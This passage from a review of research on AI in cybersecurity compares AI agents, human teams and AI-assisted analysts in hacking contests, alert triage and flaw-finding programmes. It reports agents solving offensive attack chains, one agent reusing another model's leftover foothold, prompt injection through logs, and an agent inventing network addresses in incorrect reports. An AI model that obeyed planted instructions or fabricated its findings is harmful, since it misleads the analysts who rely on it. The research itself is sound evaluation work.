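But the first-place score came from a second attempt, made after the contest. The helpers had built the agent and knew its weaknesses, including which five challenges it had failed. No human team got to retry the challenges it had failed. The developers also had an interest in making their product look good. Some of their help made up for gaps in the agent's setup, and an agent with a display and access to the password list might have needed less of it.

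A fairer test would compare an agent given the same extra time and money but no hints with one given hints by security staff who had not seen it fail. The staff would also have to help during the contest, without knowing in advance which challenges the agent would struggle with. Until someone runs such a test, the result shows that an expert can rescue a stuck agent, but not that an ordinary team with an agent would beat the agent alone.

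### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, in November 2025, was much larger and did include people without AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-assisted ones, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. They had 72 hours. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams. (The printed count, 87 of 120, comes to 72.5%.)

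Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human-only teams. The company divided the two groups' solve rates on each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. Suppose 40% of AI-assisted teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, but the AI-assisted teams' solve rate across both challenges is only about 2.2 times as high. Hack The Box also reports that teams with AI solved 27% of the challenges and teams without it solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. These figures apparently cover only teams that solved at least one challenge.

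The advantage shrinks among better teams, from 3.2 across all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. Hack The Box takes this as a sign that AI helps skilled people less, which may well be right. But part of the fall could be arithmetic, because if the best human-only teams solve 60% of the challenges, no rival can solve more than 1.67 times as many.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, a result Pogorelec (2026) put in the headline of *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Solving all 36 is an achievement, and every AI-assisted team failed the same three challenges. But there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams, and the best team in a larger group will tend to do better even when the two groups are equally good on average.

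Reports conflict on whether AI assistance makes ordinary teams faster. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* agrees about the top teams but reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used median times per challenge, so the reports may disagree because they used different kinds of average.

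The larger problem is that teams chose whether to use AI, so the ratios combine the effect of the tool with differences between the people, even though Hack The Box calls the contest a controlled comparison. Teams entering with AI had to connect an agent to the contest's systems, which takes some skill and commitment. The human-only group was probably more mixed, and more than half of its active teams solved nothing. Comparing only the best teams helps a little, but if the company took the top 5% within each group, it compared six AI-assisted teams with about 48 others.

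The company also has a commercial interest in finding AI valuable but skilled people indispensable, because it trains security staff and tests AI agents. It uses the term "near-parity" loosely, applying it to the top group, where AI-assisted teams led by a factor of about two in coding and reverse engineering. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to give them more weight than the report's advice to employers.

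NeuroGrid had no separate group of fully autonomous agents either. Hack The Box says that people oversaw all the AI teams, but doesn't make clear whether they approved every step or just watched. Tang and colleagues describe it as an AI-only contest. The "AI-assisted" teams may therefore have ranged from people who consulted a tool to agents that people left mostly alone. The contest is evidence that AI-assisted teams outperform unaided ones by an uncertain amount, but it can't show synergy.

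### RAND's trial and retest

A randomised trial avoids self-selection because chance decides who gets the tool. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that makes up a complete attack. Half could use chatbots built on leading models of August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI.

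The gains in completed chains were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that result was not significant either.

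A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean AI had no effect. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half succeeded overall, the two completion rates would need to differ by about 22 percentage points to be significant, so an 18-point gain could be real but not significant. Completion rates are also a poor measure for the harder chains, where almost nobody finishes, because they show little of the benefit of a tool that gets people halfway.

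Two studies show signs of such partial help. Aguirre and colleagues found the largest gains for novices on the opening questions of each chain, where AI seems to have given them enough knowledge or motivation to get started. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a smaller experiment in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attack tasks. Those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

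RAND then tried newer AI on the same challenges, for which human participants had been given eight hours and a chatbot. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get past frozen processes.

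In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, so at least one run did not start from scratch. This hardly affects the overall result, but it is worrying because an agent could do the same on a network whose owners had only partly cleaned up after an intrusion.

It is tempting to put the two RAND studies together and conclude that agents beat augmented people. The trouble is that the models changed at the same time as the way of working:

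| | Models of August 2025 | Claude 4.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| People with a chatbot | RAND's trial: little clear gain | Not tested |
| Agent with little guidance | Not tested | RAND's retest: everything solved |

The difference between the two filled cells could come from better models, from letting the AI run commands itself, or from taking inexperienced people out of the process. Separating these explanations would require results for the empty cells. Even then, "people with a chatbot" would no longer be the most useful comparison for 2026. It would also help to know what happens when a novice or an experienced analyst directs the newer agent.

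The William & Mary study does hold the models constant, and its agents still did better than most of the people. That suggests that better models don't fully explain the agents' advantage and that running commands directly helps. But the study compared students with the best of several agents, each with repeated attempts, so it doesn't show how much of RAND's difference comes from the way of working.

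All of these studies are hard to use as a guide to current tools because of their dates. RAND published its trial in May 2026, nine months after the models in it were at the frontier, and its own researchers had superseded the result by June. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and describe efforts to build standard tasks and versioned evaluation systems, which would let researchers repeat a trial when a new model appears. Without such repeats, a randomised trial of people with AI will usually be out of date before anyone can act on it.

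### Later contests in 2026

Contests since then haven't supplied the missing comparison. At the final of South Korea's Codegate in July 2026, an "AI hacker" entered for the first time and came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Agents succeeded at William & Mary, where the human field consisted largely of students, but an agent that beats most undergraduates may still lose to many of the specialists who reach an international final.

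Other results favour teams of people and AI, but without a proper control group. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a car-security company, announced that its team had won the car-hacking contest at August's DEF CON conference against 83 teams, finishing every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available. Several AI agents searched for weaknesses at the same time while the company's researchers reviewed the findings and chose what to do next. The company had come third a year earlier. Better AI may explain the improvement, but so may another year's experience. Readers are also unlikely to learn from a winner's press release about teams that used AI and lost.

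Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives broader figures from Project Nightfall, its 2026 contest for corporate security teams. Fifty-four teams had special accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams and 16 of the next 75. These accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, so the agents' own flags seem unlikely to explain much of the top teams' success. Human members may also have used AI under their own accounts, which the 4.2% would not include.

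Teams in that series have become faster. The median flag arrived 13.8 hours after the start in 2026, compared with 26.1 hours in 2024, and the number of teams that solved everything rose from two to 15. But the challenges and competitors also changed, and stronger teams may have adopted agents sooner. Hack The Box acknowledged in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

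### What a captured flag leaves out

Most capture-the-flag challenges test breaking in. Defenders need the same skills to find weaknesses in their own networks, though that is only one part of their job. The challenges also provide a good deal of evidence about what attackers can do. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes a contest closer to real work, in which competitors looked for holes in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies over three months in summer 2026. The winner, the security company Tenzai, used models that anyone can download.

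Contest teams also know that each challenge contains something to find, while most of what analysts in a security operations centre examine is harmless. Contest scores therefore don't measure how often a team would raise false alarms.

The flag also lets a competitor know at once whether an answer is right. An agent can often pursue nineteen wrong ideas and succeed with the twentieth, losing little but time and model fees. If it investigated the accounts clerk's suspicious login that way, it might lock nineteen innocent people out of their accounts. In real defence, somebody has to judge whether an answer is correct before acting on it. Contests may underrate what a careful person adds to an agent, because the flag removes most of the need for that judgment.

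Some categories are closer to defence than others. Forensics resembles tracing what an intruder did, and secure coding is about preventing flaws. At NeuroGrid, the AI-assisted teams' advantage was smallest in forensics (1.68 times) and largest in secure coding (5.15 times). If that pattern carried over to real work, AI would help more with preventing break-ins than with investigating them. But at William & Mary, forensics was one of the agents' better categories compared with people, so the two contests' results conflict on where defenders should expect the most help.

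The prepared systems also have no active defenders, so nobody notices the break-in, changes a password or cuts the connection. Sperisen and colleagues point out that offence-only contests leave out whatever AI does for defenders, and they call for tests in which active defenders try to stop the agent. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks because models now often solve 80% or more of the problems, but mostly by working alone on a fixed task.

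A few contests do require defence. In the final of the main DEF CON contest in August 2026, 12 teams attacked one another's systems while protecting their own. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers had penalised AI-only solutions in the qualifying round but allowed unrestricted AI use in the final. The final was a much more realistic setting for people with AI, but because every team could use it, the ranking doesn't show how much it helped.

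In the most direct test of autonomous defence, a team of AI agents placed seventh of 11, behind six teams of college students. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes the contest, in which ten student teams and one team of Anthropic's agents defended against attackers. Each student team had eight members, while the AI team had as many as 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's staff. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the AI team faced its own pair of attackers, who also used agents and controlled them closely. No team in the reported comparison combined students with Anthropic's agents, the arrangement a security manager would most want to see tested.

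## What does AI add for the people who watch for intrusions?

AI tools can now do much of the work of looking up information and writing reports in a security operations centre. In trials, analysts with AI have generally worked faster and judged more accurately than analysts without it. There is much less evidence that analysts with AI outperform the AI alone, and they do worst when the AI has wrongly marked an attack as harmless.

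### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a laptop on a university network opens an encrypted tunnel to an outside server. Students do this for their own projects, and intruders do it to keep a way in. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a security operations centre handles alerts and where AI agents could help. The paper is mainly a proposal, but the researchers built parts of the proposed system and tried an agent on ten real tickets from a university's operations centre.

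Watching for intrusions starts with collecting data from network sensors, laptops and vulnerability scanners, which record events in different formats. The researchers propose having a language model translate them all into one format, and using analysts' feedback to gradually settle how far to trust each source. They would also add outside context such as news, which they say would have helped Sony before the 2014 attack because North Korea had publicly condemned one of its films. But that claim is made in hindsight, and a system that reacted to every hostile statement about every company would also raise many false alarms.

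Detectors then score the event, for example by comparing it with known attack patterns or a learned model of normal traffic, and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold. Much of this is older machine learning rather than language models. People can adjust the threshold to trade off missed attacks against false alarms.

The alert joins a queue for triage, where an analyst decides whether it is worth pursuing. A small organisation may get a few dozen alerts a day and a large one tens of thousands. The agent that Albanese and colleagues tried reads the ticket, summarises it in plain language and suggests how serious it is.

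Investigation involves a lot of copying and pasting. An analyst looks up the outside address in a threat-intelligence service, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it, works out which device had that network address at the time, and finds its owner. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent called the Companion that does all of these lookups and drafts the report. The analyst still has to judge the evidence and add context the tools don't have, for instance that half the students on a course have just set up tunnels for an assignment.

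The analyst still makes the decision, signs the report and either closes the ticket or passes it on. The analyst also handles containment, such as cutting the laptop off from the network. Albanese and colleagues would like a language model to turn an approved plan into scripts that carry it out, but they did not test this. The Companion can only read, so a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. That seems a sensible place to start, since attackers can plant misleading instructions in the logs an agent reads, though waiting for a person gives an intruder more time. Agents also create a new job, which is configuring and supervising them. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding it to the 29 functions it lists for an operations centre.

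The agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight of the ten tickets. For the other two, it made irrelevant connections or invented details such as network addresses, looked those up, and wrote incorrect reports. It took seconds per ticket, but the researchers did not time analysts for comparison. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the test shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

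### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with harmless events, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models this base-rate problem using illustrative numbers.

In the model, three detectors watch a network, and any one of them can trigger an alert. Each detector flags 5% of harmless events, so if their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Without AI, the three together detect 95.2% of attacks. The researchers assume that AI catches 30% of the attacks each detector would otherwise miss, which raises combined detection to 98.4%. They claim that AI helps most where extra detectors have stopped adding much, but in their own results AI raises detection by 11.5 percentage points with one detector and only 3.2 with three.

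Now suppose that 2% of events are attacks. Out of 10,000 events, the detectors flag 197 of the 200 attacks and 1,401 of the 9,800 harmless events, so only about 12% of the alerts are for real attacks.

An analyst can clean this up. The model's analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks among the alerts and mistakes 5% of the false alarms for attacks. Software acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews. If p is the share of alerts reviewed, chosen at random, then the final detection and false-alarm rates are:

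detection = 0.984 × [0.90p + (1 − p)] = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10p)

false alarms = 0.143 × [0.05p + (1 − p)] = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95p)

For the same 10,000 events, that gives:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on (of 200) | Harmless events acted on | Share of actions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 197 | 1,401 | 12% |
| 25% | 192 | 1,069 | 15% |
| 50% | 187 | 736 | 20% |
| 100% | 177 | 70 | 72% |

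Full review makes the alarms far more trustworthy, but detection falls from 98.4% to about 88.5%. It has to fall because the analyst in this model can dismiss alerts but cannot find attacks that the detectors missed.

Under these equations, the best amount of review is either none or all, not somewhere in between as Aljumaily and colleagues conclude. Both rates are straight lines in p, so any fixed weighting of missed attacks against false alarms is also a straight line, with its best point at one end. Compared with no review, full review removes about 1,331 false alarms but misses about 20 more attacks. Before counting the analyst's time, full review is therefore better unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a fixed amount of analyst time per review lowers that threshold, but the best choice is still all or none.

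An in-between answer becomes possible once review stops being random. Say the AI gives each alert a probability q of being an attack, and a missed attack costs k times as much as a false alarm. Reviewing that alert is worthwhile if the expected saving from a dismissed false alarm exceeds the expected loss from a dismissed attack:

0.95 × (1 − q) > 0.10 × q × k

With k = 100, this holds only when q is below about 9%. The analyst should check the doubtful alerts and let the software act on the rest. Under the assumptions Aljumaily and colleagues make, reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would do worse than random review, because those alerts contain the most real attacks for an analyst to dismiss and the fewest false alarms to remove. They suggest instead that it would improve on random review.

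Their suggestion does make sense in a centre where unread alerts stay in the queue. There, each review can only increase the number of attacks caught, and analysts should review the most suspicious alerts first. So how much human review is worth having depends heavily on what happens to unread alerts. The model's makers acknowledge other limits. It assumes that detectors fail independently and that analysts never tire, and nobody has checked it against data from a real centre.

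### AI triage without an analyst

Language models now triage alerts well on their own, at least on test sets. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several of them 100 alerts from a public dataset, half of which were real attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98% correctly and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. Claude flagged all 50 attacks and four of the 50 false alarms, so 93% of the alerts it flagged were real attacks.

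Half is an unusually high share of real attacks, though. If only 12% of alerts were real, as in the triage model, and Claude's error rates stayed the same, about 64% of the alerts it flagged would be real. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 50 false alarms, but with a sample that small, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. On a second dataset with only five real attacks, each model missed one.

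These tests were also easier than real triage if the evidence was already at hand. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) made the AI retrieve the evidence itself, and a common way of using language models missed 40.4% of attacks. Misses were strongly associated with incomplete searches. Asking the model to check its own work within the same conversation could introduce new errors. A redesigned system had to state an explicit conclusion, which a separate process reviewed, and it needed stronger evidence before closing an alert as harmless. With the same model and alerts, it missed 3.1% of attacks.

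Changing the procedure alone produced this big improvement. If it carried over to live work, analysts would have few missed attacks left to catch, and by the override condition they could easily do more harm than good on routine alerts. The researchers still recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences, partly because an attacker may tamper with the evidence.

### Trials with analysts

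In a randomised trial at Microsoft, analysts with an AI agent did much better than analysts without one, but not better than the agent alone. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent, which sorts emails that staff report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious.

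Each analyst was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group saw the emails in random order. For the second group, the emails that the agent had flagged came first, but the analysts didn't know that an AI was involved. The third group saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues, so he planted two in each queue, a "harmless" verdict on one malicious email and a "malicious" verdict on one harmless email.

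The headline result, that analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, was calculated rather than measured. Everyone in the trial judged all 25 emails, but the calculation assumes that analysts see only the emails the agent flags, as they do in the product. It also assumes that the agent makes no errors and that about 12% of reported emails are malicious. If the agent instead catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its flags are correct and 20% of emails are malicious, the figure drops to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the agent filtering out emails it labels harmless, without an analyst checking them.

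The trial contains enough information to check for synergy, although Bono doesn't present it that way. The table uses precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the detection rate). F1 is an average of the two that falls sharply if either is low. Bono either measured or assumed the agent's own scores.

| | Analysts alone | Analysts who check the agent's flags | Agent alone |
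|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without errors: precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent without errors: recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Agent without errors: F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Agent at 80%: precision | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Agent at 80%: recall | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Agent at 80%: F1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The augmentation gain is large in both cases, but neither shows synergy. With the less accurate agent, analysts removed some false alarms but also dismissed some real attacks, the same trade-off as in the triage model. Bono interprets the results as showing that productivity rose without any loss of protection. I would be more careful with the 80% case, where the assisted analysts' recall was nine points below that of analysts working alone, or four points after adjusting for experience. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the true loss could still be larger than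 the three points he had named as acceptable.

The planted errors show that analysts relied too much on the agent when it cleared an email. Those who saw its verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of them. But they were no more likely than the control group to accept a false "malicious" verdict, perhaps because they spent more time on malicious emails.

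Bono concludes that analysts needn't look at emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway, but his numbers make this a close call. If one of 20 cleared emails is malicious, analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch it 54% of the time and wrongly flag an average of 2.7 of the others, or about five false alarms for each extra catch. The trial gave analysts four points for correctly classifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, and under that scoring skipping the cleared emails is slightly better. But a single successful phishing email could easily do more harm than five false alarms. A centre could also have analysts check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts, which should catch more of the agent's misses.

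In an earlier Microsoft trial, from 2023, 149 novices used a security assistant built on GPT-4. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that they were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. The survey describes the trial as an unblinded evaluation by the vendor that was not peer reviewed.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the Australian research agency CSIRO, who had no product to sell. None of the participants was a professional analyst. Thirty-four judged emails with help from Llama 2, a small and already old model, and 24 judged samples of network traffic with help from GPT-4. Everyone also did the task unaided. On emails, the F1 score was 0.81 for people alone, 0.75 for the AI alone and 0.84 for the two together. On network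 traffic, the scores were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.77.

At face value, the results show synergy on both tasks, but each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples in each condition. The AI's own scores seem to be based on six emails and four traffic samples, so one different answer from the AI would change its scores a lot. Everyone in the traffic task also worked unaided first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

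In the conversations, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 28 times and from a right answer to its wrong one eight times. They ignored correct advice in another 14 cases. In the email task, they were more likely to follow the AI when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right. The AI helped overall here because it was rarely wrong outright. It was more often inconclusive, which may be useful in an assistant for beginners.

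### Assistants in live operations

Banstola and colleagues watched analysts use AI on real alerts. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working in a university's operations centre, where they built an AI tool called the Companion and offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, but three of them accounted for 100 of those tickets. The Companion used open models small enough to run on a single machine inside the centre, so no sensitive data left the network.

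The analysts used the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgement. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. On about a third of the tickets, they deleted the recommendation and took no action, often keeping nearly everything else.

Much of the disagreement came from analysts' knowledge of their own network. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of tunnel as in the example above, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students. None of the tools the Companion could query contained that fact. This is a good reason to keep an analyst, at least until someone adds the fact to the Companion's instructions, which analysts could edit.

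In seven cases, the Companion labeled an alert malicious but the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the AI. In that case, it reported a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background notes as though it were on the user's computer. Most of the others were disagreements about how to weigh a suspicious pattern against an address's clean reputation.

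Analysts rarely made corrections in the other direction. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of the Companion's harmless verdicts and raised only two of its uncertain ones to malicious. All 38 may have been right, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, and analysts in Microsoft's trial tended to miss the AI's errors when it wrongly called a threat harmless. Practitioners seem aware of the danger. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, whose usual worry shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through over-reliance as they delegated more to language models.

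Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks, because its text could have been made up and checking it meant repeating every lookup. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use picked up noticeably. The investigation itself hadn't changed, but it was easier to check. An assistant that analysts can't check quickly may not save them any time. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites another deployed tool that explained its output but saw little use and did not make analysts more accurate.

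Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. They compared measured times with analysts' recollections of how long the work takes by hand, and analysts chose which tickets to bring to the Companion, so the real saving could be quite different.

Microsoft researchers have also looked for time savings in data from live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting generative AI was associated with a drop of about 30% in the average time to resolve a security incident. The result held under several ways of modelling the data. However, organisations may adopt an assistant while they are improving other things, and the researchers say they cannot establish cause because of factors they could not observe.

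A follow-up study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), has the same problem. It found that AI adoption was associated with improvements in four measures, including how often analysts had to reopen an incident and how long they took to classify an alert about leaked data.

Everyday use may be more modest than any of these studies suggest. The 2026 survey describes 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. They wanted to understand a command in 31% of the queries and wanted help with writing in 22%. Only some of the analysts kept using GPT-4.

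### Defence as a repeated game

Triage experiments treat each alert as a separate question, but a real attacker reacts to what the defender does. Researchers use simplified games to study this interaction. In earlier games by Prébot, Du, González and colleagues, people defended against scripted attackers or alongside software agents. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), a Rutgers University study, tested whether people defend better when they can see a forecast of the attacker's behaviour.

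Eighty online workers from the software industry each played 40 rounds on a network of six nodes holding different amounts of data. In each round the player chose one node to protect while a program chose one to attack, and the attack succeeded if the choices differed. The score was the share of data that stayed safe. The program learned from its results, so its attacks were mostly random in the early rounds and more targeted later. All players saw the payoffs and the result of each round, and half also saw probabilities for where the attack would go, but no recommended move.

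The forecasts made no reliable difference overall to how much data players protected. Players who saw them protected 85.9% of the data, and the others protected 85.3% (95% interval for the difference, −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points). But players with forecasts finished sooner, in 378 seconds on average compared with 460. They may have decided more efficiently, or followed the forecasts without much thought.

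Skill can make little difference to the score. If both sides chose at random, an attack would succeed five times in six and each success would expose a sixth of the data on average, so 86.1% (1 − 5/36) would stay safe. Players scored about the same, though their attacker became less random as the game went on.

Two automated defenders played the same game as the people. People did better in the first ten rounds, the machines in the next ten, and people again in the last twenty. The late lead is more relevant because the attacker was choosing deliberately by then, but it was small, and the spreads of scores overlapped throughout. Aref and colleagues treat the comparison with machines as descriptive only.

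Unlike the machines, people were also about 21 percentage points more likely to protect the same node again after a success than after a failure. An attacker who noticed this habit could presumably exploit it, which would be one reason to have software suggest the next move, although the study did not test that.

The game is very different from work in an operations centre. The players were not security analysts, and they chose which version to play by accepting one of two job listings, so the groups may have differed from the start. With 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting a small one would take about 175 professional defenders per group.

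## Does finding software flaws faster make defenders safer?

Finding flaws faster makes defenders safer only if the repairs reach the machines that people use, and in 2026 repair fell far behind discovery. AI tools found tens of thousands of possible flaws in widely used software, but the best-documented programme had recorded only a few hundred repairs after five months. More repairs would also help the analysts who watch for intrusions, because each repair closes a way in before an intruder can use it.

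### From discovery to installation

Protecting users from a software flaw takes seven steps. Someone discovers the flaw, perhaps by noticing that an odd request crashes a web server. Someone then confirms that it is real and that an attacker could use it. The finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a repair (a patch), test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. Whoever runs each affected machine then has to install the patch.

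Until that last step, a discovery helps both sides, because attackers can use the same information that maintainers need to repair the flaw. Secrecy helps during the early steps, but it ends when the patch is released, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what changed. The release therefore makes updated machines safer and the rest less safe. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the delay gives people time to update.

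A rough inequality shows when searching for a flaw pays off. Let r be the probability that attackers would have found it on their own, which would expose every machine. If defenders find it first and release a patch, only the share u of machines without the patch stays exposed, and attackers manage to build a working attack from the patch with probability e. The search lowers the expected exposure if:

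e × u < r

Suppose e is 0.8 and half of all machines go without the patch. The search then helps only if attackers had more than a 40% chance of finding the flaw themselves. If 90% of machines get the patch, the threshold drops to 8%. Better AI in attackers' hands probably raises both e and r, so it doesn't settle the matter either way, while faster installation always helps. (The inequality ignores timing, and leaks before the patch is ready.)

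### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The main controlled test of automated finding and repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction. The contest therefore tested autonomous agents, not augmented teams. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the combined results:

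| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Code analysed | 54 million lines |
| Cost per successful task | about $152 |

DARPA elsewhere reports that the systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%. Those percentages match 54 found and 43 patched out of 63, so the two accounts may use different totals. By either account, the systems had improved a lot since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

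The $152 is the cost per "task", which could be either a patch or a proof that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although that figure includes seven teams' overlapping work and leaves out the real flaws. The combined results also overstate what any single system achieved. According to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* (2025), the runner-up found 28 flaws and patched 19.

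The systems did less well at repairing the real flaws. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in programs written in C, an older language in which memory errors are common. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* adds that maintainers had found and patched one of those six in parallel. Six flaws are too few to estimate a success rate, but a lot of the internet's basic software is written in C.

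The contest also did not involve persuading a maintainer to accept a patch or getting anyone to install it, so the 45 minutes excludes the time those steps take.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The partners build or maintain software that much of the internet relies on. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, each of which had to meet security requirements.

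After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic and its partners reported these figures themselves, though Mozilla's counts flaws that were fixed, not just found.

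Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and there the numbers shrank at each step. By 22 May, the count of high- and critical-severity flaws was:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some unchecked reports, which a few maintainers had asked to receive directly. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work for people who already had too much.

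By about September, the total had grown to 26,153 findings of all severities. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a subset of them. The ledger marked 202 of its 2,736 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of all findings, and somewhere between 8% and 17% of those that had reached maintainers. In May that last share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), so repair was catching up a little.

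Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings people checked were real. He notes that the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 247 make up 9% of the ledger, about what a 91% success rate would produce, and withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than repairing a real flaw. But most of the other entries have not been fixed yet, and further withdrawals could prove him right.

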